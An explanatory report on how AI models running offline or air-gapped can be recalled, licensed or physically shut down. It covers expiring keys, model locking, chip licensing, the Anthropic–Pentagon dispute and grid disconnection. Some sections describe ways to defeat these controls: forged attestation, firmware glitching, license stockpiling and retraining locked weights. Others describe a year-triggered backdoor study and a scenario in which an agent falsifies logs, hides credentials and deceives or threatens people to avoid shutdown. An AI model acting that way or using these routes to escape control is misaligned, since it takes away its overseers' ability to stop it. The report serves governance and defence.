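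The air-gapped form of Google Distributed Cloud needs no network connection. Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Staff download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and compare its hash with the published one, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A matching hash shows that the file is intact, provided an attacker couldn't also have replaced the published hash.

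Cirrascale, which rents out AI hardware, offers Gemini on a single sealed server that can run without an outside connection. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the design in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The server keeps the model only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down and records a violation, and the customer has to send it back. To install a new version of Gemini, the customer either connects the server briefly to Google over a private line or swaps it for another one.

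Driggers didn't explain how the server reloads its current model after a power cut. If the server has to contact Google, as it does for a new version, anyone on site could stop the model by switching off the power, but nobody there could restart it. The hospital would also have no older version on the disk to return to. It would need backup power, and probably a spare server that was already running.

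Cirrascale's product page mentions neither model updates nor an end date for the license. If the license has none, a sealed server with a steady power supply could keep running a faulty model for years.

### Open models on government systems

US government agencies can also run open-weight models on isolated networks. In June 2026, Palantir, which sells data software to governments, announced a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can retrain these models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

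Retraining makes a recall harder even when an agency wants to cooperate. If NVIDIA found a fault and published the hash of the affected model, the agency's retrained copy would have a different hash but could still have the fault. The agency therefore needs to record which original model each of its copies came from.

| Offering | How new versions arrive | Longest overrun during a partition |
|---|---|---|
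| Claude in an AI Factory | AWS supplies them | Not disclosed |
| Gemini on a connected server | Google manages the software | About 30 minutes |
| Gemini on Cirrascale's air-gapped server | Private connection or replacement server | No limit disclosed |
| Nemotron on an agency's network | The agency retrains or installs them | No limit, unless the agency sets one |

The companies also disclose little about telemetry. AWS presumably collects some, since it operates the machines, and a permanently disconnected server can't send any. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, in the company's reference design for protected models, the model's provider decides which events the software reports, and whoever runs the machines decides whether to collect them. The operator can then see signs of faults without seeing the prompts or the weights.

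### Releasing a key to a protected machine

A vendor that wants to keep control of weights on a customer's server can encrypt them and release the key only to software it trusts. At the hospital, this could work as follows:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights and sends the file to the hospital. It can travel by any route, because nobody can use it without the key.
2. The hospital's server starts a confidential virtual machine, using software supplied by the vendor. The server's administrator can switch this machine off but can't read its memory. The AI chips also switch to a protected mode.
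3. The processor and AI chips calculate hashes of the software they have loaded. They put these in signed attestation reports, along with a nonce from the vendor.
4. The vendor's key server checks the signatures, the nonce and the hashes.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key with a time limit, such as five hours. It encrypts this message so that only the protected machine can read it.
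6. The protected machine decrypts the weights in its own memory and runs the model.
7. It regularly sends new reports to extend the time limit. If the limit passes without an extension, it erases the key and the decrypted weights.

The vendor can't take the key back from the protected machine while the connection is down, so the software on that machine has to erase it on time. The vendor can rely on the software to do this because the attestation report shows that the hospital is running the approved software. The software also needs a clock that the hospital's administrator can't set back.

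NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists what can go wrong in such a system, including restarts, expired attestation data and key server failure. It also provides for disabling key release in an emergency. This would stop the hospital from getting a new key, but a server that already had one would keep it until the time limit passed or the machine restarted.

A restart erases the protected machine's memory, including the key. Suppose the hospital's link fails at 11 pm with five hours left on the key, and the power flickers at 11:30. The server can't request the key again, so the model stays off even though it had permission to run until 4 am. A battery would prevent this. Alternatively, the processor could store an encrypted copy of the key that only the same software on the same chip could open. The software would then need a secure clock that kept running through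 the power cut.

Rolling back also requires a key if the older version on the hospital's disk is encrypted, and the vendor has to release that key before the link fails. In the earlier example, version 7 could take over from version 8 for 12 hours, so version 7's key would have to last 17 hours from the last contact.

Attestation is also harder at air-gapped sites. NVIDIA's standard tools for checking a chip's report contact the company's online services, which supply the expected hashes and show whether NVIDIA has revoked the chip's certificate. An isolated site needs a local copy of this information, which can go out of date. If NVIDIA revoked a compromised chip's certificate, a key server inside the site would keep accepting that chip until someone brought in an updated copy.

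A key server inside the hospital also weakens the vendor's control, just as an on-site license server does for ordinary software.

### Model locking

Encrypted weights have to be decrypted before use. Model locking instead changes the weights so that they give useful results only when the hardware applies a secret key during the calculation. An unlocked copy therefore never needs to exist on the customer's machine.

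A simple form of locking hides the signs of some weights. Suppose one small part of a model multiplies the inputs 1, 2 and 3 by the weights 5, −2 and 1 and adds the results to get 4. The vendor reverses the signs of the first and third weights before shipping the model. Without the key, the same inputs give −12, and errors like this throughout a model would make its answers useless. A chip with the key reverses those signs again during the calculation and gets 4.

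In 2020, researchers at the University of Maryland proposed training a model with such a key and building the key into trusted hardware. Someone who copied the weights to an ordinary computer would get poor results. But with enough of the right data, a thief may be able to retrain the locked model to work without the key, probably for much less than the cost of training a new model.

Locking ties a model to certain hardware but doesn't limit how long it runs. If the hospital's chip holds the key permanently, the faulty model can keep running for as long as the hospital is disconnected. The vendor would need to make the key expire, or use a chip that requires a current license before it applies the key.

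### Physical attacks and plaintext copies

Confidential computing can keep out a server's administrator and other software on the machine, but it is weaker against someone who can open the case. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor to record the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always turned the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled output, so the researchers could recover secret keys from the recording.

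One of those keys signed attestation reports for an Intel processor. An attacker with that key could forge a report describing a protected machine and send it from an unprotected one. The report would pass the checks on the vendor's key server, which would then release the key to the weights. The researchers also used forged reports to get around the protections on NVIDIA's AI chips. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protections.

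The attack takes skill and time alone with the server. A hospital's night staff are unlikely to try it, but a government that wanted to keep a withdrawn model could devote the resources to it. A sealed case that erases its keys when opened, like the one on Cirrascale's self-disabling server, makes the attack harder if its sensors detect the intrusion.

Key release and locking both fail if someone obtains a copy of the weights that is neither encrypted nor locked, whether through an attack or from an employee of the vendor. That person can run the model on any suitable hardware with the license check removed. Changing the encryption key afterward protects only future copies.

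A developer that publishes open weights releases them unencrypted, so it has no decryption key to withdraw. It can take down the download page, warn users and end its support. It could also terminate the license, which might persuade a hospital to stop using the model but wouldn't stop someone willing to ignore it.

An organization can still build its own controls around an open-weight model. A government department could encrypt its retrained model, send it to 50 field offices and release keys that expire after a day. The department would be the authorizer, and it could stop the model at an office that lost contact. This works as long as staff at that office can't download the original model and use that instead.

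### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a US court case depended partly on whether a developer could disable a model inside a military network. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts its business with the military and military contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

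In a court filing that month, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or change the model's behavior before or during a military operation if it believed the military was crossing the company's red lines. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, denied in a sworn declaration that the company could do this. He said that Anthropic had no kill switch or back door, that its staff couldn't log in to military systems to change or stop a model, and that it could supply an update only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider.

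On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. The court also asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Both rulings were interim, and neither court decided what a developer can technically do to a model on a classified network.

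The two sides' technical claims are partly compatible. Ramasamy's account mainly concerned models that Anthropic had already delivered, and a network that accepts no outside commands would block any order to stop them. The government also worried about changes made before delivery. Anthropic trains each new version, so it could make one that refused certain military tasks, or decline to supply one at all. The Pentagon could keep using the old version in either case, as long as its permission to run didn't expire.

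Testing could settle some of the disagreement. The Pentagon could run a model on an isolated machine with the clock set a year ahead and check whether it stopped. Ruling out a hidden trigger in the weights would be harder. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models in 2024 to write flawed code when a prompt gave a particular year, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. This shows a trigger is possible but is not evidence that Anthropic put one in a military model.

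Ramasamy's account also implies that if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in a model on a classified network, it could warn the Pentagon but couldn't stop the model.

### Recall against continuity

Developers and regulators want to be able to recall models because many problems show up only after release. A developer may learn that criminals are using a model, or that a new version makes an old safety problem much worse than anyone had thought.

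Customers worry that the vendor will use the same power for other reasons, such as to comply with a government order like the one behind Anthropic's June 2026 suspension. A vendor could also go bankrupt, raise its prices or lose an export license. Forrester, a research company, writes that Google Cloud and Microsoft use partnerships with local companies to address fears that a foreign provider holds a "kill switch". Such a partnership helps only if the local company can keep the system running without the foreign provider.

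In many recalls, the hospital would switch the model off as soon as the vendor phoned. An expiring key matters only if the vendor can't reach anyone or the hospital disagrees. Disagreement is the case where regulators most want the power to force a shutdown and where customers most fear that power.

The case for forcing a shutdown is therefore stronger when a model can harm people outside the organization that runs it. The hospital has good reasons to protect its own patients, and it may know better than the vendor how dangerous a night without the model would be. A company whose model could help attack other companies' computers would bear little of the harm if the model ran longer than it should, so its wish to keep the model running deserves less weight. A vendor could reasonably give the hospital a long lease and the company a short one, even for the same weights.

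Some customers will not let anyone outside their organization have the power to stop their systems. Cornelißen recommends open-weight models to organizations that must be able to continue without a vendor. A strict recall system could therefore push cautious customers toward models that nobody can recall. Vendors could reduce this risk by stating in the contract when they would withhold a key, but a contract can't stop a government from ordering them to withhold one.

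### Shared control

Splitting the key between the vendor and the hospital could prevent either from starting the model alone. Suppose the key is 1011. The vendor holds the random number 0110, and the hospital holds 1101. To recover the key, they compare the two numbers digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. Neither can learn anything about the key from its own number. Real keys are much longer, but the same method works.

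The protected machine combines the two shares in its memory, so splitting the key doesn't stop a model that is already running. To stop it, the machine also has to erase the combined key when its time limit passes and then request both shares again. If the link is down, the hospital can supply only its own share, and the model stops as it would with an ordinary lease.

Shared control is also only partly equal. Requiring two approvals can limit who starts, renews or updates the model, but the hospital can always unplug the server. By Ramasamy's account, Anthropic and the Pentagon already share control of updates, because Anthropic has to supply a new version and the government has to approve it. While the network connection is down, that arrangement leaves the old version in place.

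A third party could settle disagreements between the vendor and the hospital. Suppose the vendor, the hospital and the national health regulator each hold a share of the key, and any two shares can recover it. The regulator and the hospital could then renew the model's permission if the vendor went bankrupt or a foreign government ordered it to stop. If the vendor found a real fault, it could ask the regulator not to renew.

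| Whose approval a renewal needs | If the hospital can't reach the vendor | If the hospital can't reach anyone |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's | Stops when the time limit passes | Stops when the time limit passes |
| Both the vendor's and the hospital's | Stops when the time limit passes | Stops when the time limit passes |
| Either the vendor's or the hospital's | Can keep running | Can keep running |
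| Any two of the vendor's, hospital's and regulator's | Can keep running if the regulator agrees | Stops when the time limit passes |

The two-of-three rule is most useful when only the vendor is out of reach. It also means that during a recall, the vendor can no longer stop the model just by staying silent and has to persuade the regulator in time. If the regulator's office renews automatically at night, a model found to be faulty at 8 pm could remain in use until someone arrives in the morning.

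If the hospital loses contact with everyone, the regulator can't help either. The regulator could leave its share at the hospital in a sealed device that would approve a fixed number of extra days, but those days would add to the longest possible overrun, as a grace period does.

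## Licenses enforced inside AI chips

A license check inside an AI chip is harder to remove than one in an ordinary program, because removing it requires getting false software past the chip's defenses or altering its circuits. Researchers call this approach offline licensing. The chip needs a license but no constant connection, so the approach can work even at an air-gapped site. Staff could bring the licenses in on a storage device, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

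Most of these proposals aim to make smuggled chips useless or to prevent unapproved training of powerful models, so the authorizer would usually be a government, not the vendor of the hospital's model. A chip license covers everything the chip does. If it lapses, version 8 of the hospital's model stops and the hospital can't roll back to version 7 on that chip, so its fallback would have to rely on ordinary processors or people.

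### A license check in firmware

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip. In 2024, Petrie proposed adding a license check through a firmware update, which could also cover chips that customers already own. Each license is a small file that contains a number of clock cycles, the ID of one chip, a license number and a regulator's signature. The chip would use it like this:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware. It then looks in its memory for a license.
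2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip ID and the license number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the license number, so that nobody can use the license twice, and adds the allowed cycles to a usage meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it does no more calculations until somebody supplies one.

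Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about 6.8 days at an assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second. An owner who halved the chip's speed would get about 13.6 days from the same license but half as much computation each day. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count is a close guide to how long a chip has run.

The chip has to record used license numbers in memory that the owner can't reset, such as the one-way fuses in anti-rollback counters. If each license burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need each license to last about 18 days to cover five years. A shortage of protected memory could therefore force the regulator to accept longer licenses, and so longer overruns.

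For chips with no suitable memory, Petrie suggests that the chip send the regulator a request with a new nonce every time it starts. That prevents reuse of old licenses, but a chip that restarted during a network outage couldn't get permission to run.

### Stored licenses and stockpiling

A chip with spare licenses can keep working through an outage. With one new license in use and three in reserve, the hospital's chips could run for about 27 days without contact, so a regulator might have to wait that long for them to stop.

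An owner who expects a halt could apply for licenses early and save them, which Petrie calls stockpiling. The example license has no end date, so an owner who saved 54 of them could run a chip nonstop for a year, starting at any time.

Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to sign more licenses only after an attestation shows that the chip has used the earlier ones. The regulator could cap each chip's reserve at, say, three licenses. The cap would hold during a partition because no new licenses could arrive. An owner could still keep some chips switched off and start them when the others ran out of licenses. An end date on each license would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that the owner couldn't set back.

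Power cuts use up the reserve faster because, in the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current license. With three licenses in reserve, the chip could keep working after three power cuts, but a fourth would stop it. Repeated power cuts in one night could use up licenses meant to last 27 days. The chip could save the remainder of its current license if it had rewritable memory that nobody outside the chip could alter, but many chips may not have such memory.

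### Thousands of checks on one chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware check once can unlock the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this by placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the chip's ordinary circuits. Each block controls some logic the chip needs. For example, a block might operate a switch that sends data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1.

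The blocks get their permission separately:

1. Each block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. Another part of the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce.
4. Each block checks its license against a public key built into its wiring and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls.

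The signature check takes up most of a block. Petrie estimates that it needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Suppose an attack works on any one block 99.9 percent of the time, and the attacker has to defeat all 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of unlocking the chip is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. The calculation doesn't cover a flaw that all the blocks share, such as a weakness in the signature method. Petrie also wants designers to place the security circuits beside the logic they control, so that a failed attempt is likely to damage the chip.

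Some blocks of the chip could use up their allowance before others, and the chip might then briefly produce wrong answers. The hospital's server should therefore monitor the remaining allowance and switch to its fallback before any block runs out.

### Losing power and network together

Every block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. If the hospital loses power and its network connection in the same storm, its AI chips stay disabled after the power returns, even if the authorizer is willing to let them run. Saved licenses don't work because each one matches a nonce from before the power cut.

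Staff would have to export the new nonces, get them to the authorizer by another route and bring back the licenses. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, enough for several hundred blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have 160 kilobytes. At that size, a hospital with eight chips could send its nonces from a phone. A data center with 100,000 chips would have 16 gigabytes to send, which fits on a small drive but could take hours over a slow satellite link. If the power failed again before the licenses arrived, the blocks would generate new nonces and staff would have to start again.

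The operators of a secretive site might also object to exporting data that they can't read. Petrie acknowledges that people could worry about hidden messages among the nonces, especially at air-gapped data centers.

| What fails | Firmware license (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Network only | Runs on the current license and any in reserve | Runs on the allowance already loaded |
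| Power, briefly | Loses the rest of the current license and starts the next | Needs new licenses, which the network can deliver |
| Both | Runs only if it has a license in reserve | Stays off until licenses arrive by another route |

Battery power therefore matters more with the 2025 design. A battery that keeps the chips on for a few minutes while a generator starts could prevent days without a license.

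Petrie also describes a block that makes each nonce from its own ID and a counter in permanent memory, so it doesn't need a random number generator. The authorizer could predict the next few nonces and sign licenses for them in advance, which would let a site restart without contact. But an owner could also stockpile those licenses. With either kind of block, an owner can use a license meant for restarting an isolated chip after a storm to restart a chip that the authorizer wants to keep off.

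### Restricted modes

Some designs would limit a chip when its license expires instead of stopping it. Petrie and colleagues' proposal for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) puts a second processor between the AI chip and everything outside it. This "guarantee processor" has access to the data going in and out, so it can enforce rules about what the chip does. A license might cover all use of the chip or only certain actions, such as very large training runs.

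When a license expires, a FlexHEG device could fall back to a baseline set of rules that nobody can take away. The baseline might allow any work on a small group of chips, or permanently allow particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it limits the licensing authority's power over owners.

This would protect the hospital from losing its scan reader over a foreign dispute, but it could also make the faulty model impossible to stop. A server with eight chips might count as a small group, and the authorities might have approved version 8 before anyone found the fault. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not learn how dangerous a model is until long after its release, and that it would be hard to make owners update the baseline. Petrie suggests future work on having the blocks tie a license to particular weights.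 If that worked, the authorizer could stop version 8 and leave version 7 running.

RAND, a research organization, described another approach in 2024. Under its scheme, a chip whose license expired would drop to 1 percent of its normal performance (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A training run that took three months at full speed would then take 25 years.

A chip slowed to 1 percent of its normal speed may still be fast enough for a hospital. If the model normally needs two seconds of chip time to read a scan, it would need 200 seconds on the slowed chip, and could still read all 200 of the day's scans in about 11 hours. RAND's approach would suit a regulator worried about large training runs, but it wouldn't reliably stop a faulty model already in use.

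If FlexHEG licenses needed signatures from a majority of several governments, a dispute among them could hold up every renewal.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Chips already on sale have some of the features needed to enforce licenses. NVIDIA's documents for the H100 describe firmware signature checks and protection against loading old firmware, but not how much protected memory is free for recording licenses. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware license would take about three months to demonstrate and six to make robust.

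NVIDIA tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie thinks a license check would be simpler because it doesn't have to recognize a particular kind of work. But within weeks of launching the first of those chips, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit in some cases, and by 2022 mining programs could get around it. A license would at least need stronger protection than that limit had, and the manufacturer would have to avoid signing a version without the check.

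Intel charged customers to unlock extra features on server processors through a licensing program called Intel On Demand. Ansari reports that RAND cited it as a precedent. Intel seems to have ended the program, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, and its public code was archived in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware attributes the program's end to its unpopularity, which makes it better evidence about what customers will pay for than about whether the technology works.

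Nobody has built a complete off-switch of the kind Petrie describes. Ansari placed off-switches in AI chips in the research and development category, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. FlexHEG is in the same category.

New hardware would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. They estimate that older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the work began in January 2027, the old chips would stop being useful for this between late 2030 and late 2034. A hospital could use them for longer, since reading scans needs far less computing power than training an advanced model. Petrie and Aarne also consider adding a FlexHEG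 device to chips already in use. This would be faster, but an owner could remove the device more easily.

### Tampering by the owner

An owner who has the chip can attack it physically. Petrie and Aarne explain that disturbing a chip's power supply as it checks a signature can make it accept unapproved firmware. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore rate the tamper resistance of firmware licensing as low.

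The security blocks should resist such attacks better. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with a billion-dollar budget from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats a determined government as a harder case. The design could therefore meet its main goal even if someone unlocked a few chips at great expense. But if those few chips were enough to run the model that the authorizer wanted to stop, the model could keep running.

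Ansari argues that designers should make tampering detectable by inspectors, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can resist every attack. During a partition, however, nobody learns of a broken seal until an inspector arrives. Petrie and Aarne conclude that detection is enough for checking what an owner has done with a chip, but that a promise about future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone opens it. Such an enclosure works without a connection, but its false alarm rate must be very low, because a hospital cut off by a flood couldn't easily replace a chip disabled by mistake.

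*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. Kulp is one of the main developers of offline licensing and led RAND's work on it.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

If someone steals the authorizer's signing key, the chips have to stop trusting the matching public key. The firmware design stores that public key in the firmware, so an update can replace it. An isolated chip won't receive that update, and an owner using forged licenses has no reason to install it.

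In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit. This protects it from accidental changes and tampering, but also means nobody can replace it if someone steals the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split evenly among ten keys, a thief with one private key could unlock 100,000 chips instead of all of them.

The chip manufacturer's firmware-signing key is also dangerous if stolen, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that doesn't check for a license. Petrie's proposal to divide the regulator's signing power among several regulators wouldn't prevent this, so the manufacturer has to guard its key as carefully as the regulator's key is guarded.

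If the authorizer lost every copy of its private key, chips with the matching public key built into their circuits could not be updated to accept a new one. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

### Signature methods that weaken

A license check also fails if someone finds a way to forge signatures without the key. Petrie's main security block uses a common signature method, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). A chip may stay in use for many years after its maker has permanently built this algorithm into the hardware.

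On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the standards that NIST has adopted to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

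Anthropic and OpenAI's statement about the encryption flaws their models found names no algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected, and Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. A chip designer therefore can't tell from the statement whether ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves, is still a safe choice. But the statement does strengthen the case against building any single signature method permanently into a chip, because the owner of a chip with a weak method in its wiring has to replace the chip, while the two companies can replace the software on their servers within months.

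Newer signature schemes can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No working product was affected, but a designer who had already built HAWK into a chip would have had no easy way to fix it.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, some of which should resist quantum computers. An attacker would then have to defeat every kind. One variant uses no cryptographic algorithm. The factory stores 10,000 secret random bits in the block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce specifies 50 of those bits, and a valid license has to supply them.

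Each license reveals up to 50 secret bits, so 100 licenses could reveal half of all the secret bits. An attacker who had recorded all 100 would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, from 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations. If the block accepted only one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year. Petrie would make 100 licenses last five years by issuing them monthly instead of daily, assuming that the chip rarely restarts.

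Mixing blocks makes forgery harder but renewal more complicated. The hospital's chip would need valid licenses for every kind of block, so a fault in any one licensing service could stop the chip. Frequent power cuts would also use up the secret bits.

### NVIDIA, China and the Chip Security Act

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 chips it had designed for the Chinese market contained a back door. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that NVIDIA already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and NVIDIA denied there was one.

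The following week, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's case against kill switches. He argued that a switch built into hardware is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He added that chip owners would have no choice about the switch, unlike phone owners, who can choose whether to turn on a feature that finds or erases a lost phone. Reber also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project that would have let officials decrypt private phone calls. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it.

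*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that supports research on chip licensing, had already cited Clipper as an example to avoid. It contrasted Clipper with the security module in Apple's phones, which blocks unapproved software while protecting the user's privacy. A license check doesn't need to read anyone's data. Petrie and colleagues also propose publishing FlexHEG's design so that buyers can look for back doors. A suspicious buyer would still have to confirm that the chips it received matched the published design, perhaps by taking some apart.

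CNAS also maintains that offline licensing doesn't imply a power to shut chips down at will, and it doesn't advocate such a power. How close licensing comes to that power depends on the length of the license and the rules for refusing a renewal. If a license lasts 6.8 days and a government can refuse to renew it for any reason, a foreign customer could lose the use of its chips within a week. A one-year license that the government had to renew unless a court found a violation would give the customer much more security but be of little use in an emergency.

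Reber's warning about hackers also applies to licensing. An attacker could destroy the signing keys or block renewals, even though there is no stop command to send.

Supporters also argue that licensing could let companies sell chips to more countries. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if governments could be confident that smuggled chips would stop working, they would have less reason to ban sales to places that smugglers use. But China's reaction to the H20 suggests that some customers would prefer to buy elsewhere. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is that many states wouldn't accept another country's power to switch off their computers.

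Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. As drafted, it would require some way of tracking the chips, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

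The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) also reported plans for three such measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill on 3 December. These are probably the same three bills. Congress still had to pass the defense bill.

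Tracking a chip's location differs from licensing it because a tracked chip would keep running after losing its connection, unless its designers had made it stop when it couldn't confirm where it was. A chip that reports its location over a network also can't do so while disconnected, so the authorities can't tell a smuggled chip from one in a hospital with a broken cable.

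## Stopping a system on site by power, network or hand

When no command can reach a machine and its permission hasn't run out, somebody can still go to the building and stop it. At the hospital, a technician can unplug the server. Servers often have two power cables on separate circuits, so both have to come out. A large data center is harder to stop, especially if its operator won't help. People often suppose the government could then cut off its electricity.

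### When cutting the power would help

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined that idea for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. They conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control, US officials could not lawfully cut its power fast enough. They put disconnection from the grid last in a series of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

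| Response | Who carries it out | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
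| Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| Disconnect the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

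In an extreme emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore chose a milder example, in which a moderately dangerous agent runs on machines that somebody can identify. A mid-sized company licenses a developer's closed weights, retrains the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data center, a building where companies rent computing space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments it calls consulting fees. It also creates new credentials under the company's account, so nobody has a complete list of the credentials to revoke. The developer has no control over the retrained agent, and the company notices nothing because the agent falsifies its logs.

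Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable agent could make all the earlier responses fail together by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

Even in this example, the data center's operator could switch off the rented machines, and a court could order it to if it refused. Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily, and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". Their paper covers only US authority over the places where models run, and assumes the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else.

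### Finding the machines and outlasting their generators

The paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can shut it down, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Finding it is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. They judged that governments could already track chip shipments and inspect data centers, but that no one had yet built a working prototype of a chip that can prove its own location.

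Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Virginia has had at least three such events since 2024, probably including these two.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes an event on 10 July 2024 in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A device on a transmission line failed, and automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused six voltage drops within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. Nearby data centers switched about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their own supplies.

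Batteries took over at once and could run the equipment until generators started. Some sites used a flywheel, a heavy spinning wheel, to supply power during that time. Many data centers also counted the voltage drops. They were typically set to disconnect from the grid after three drops in a minute and stay off it until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand did not return for hours.

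A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a line failure led data centers using about 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup power without warning. Operators took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the required limits. Regulators now want standards that keep data centers connected during brief faults, but the data centers would still have their backup generators.

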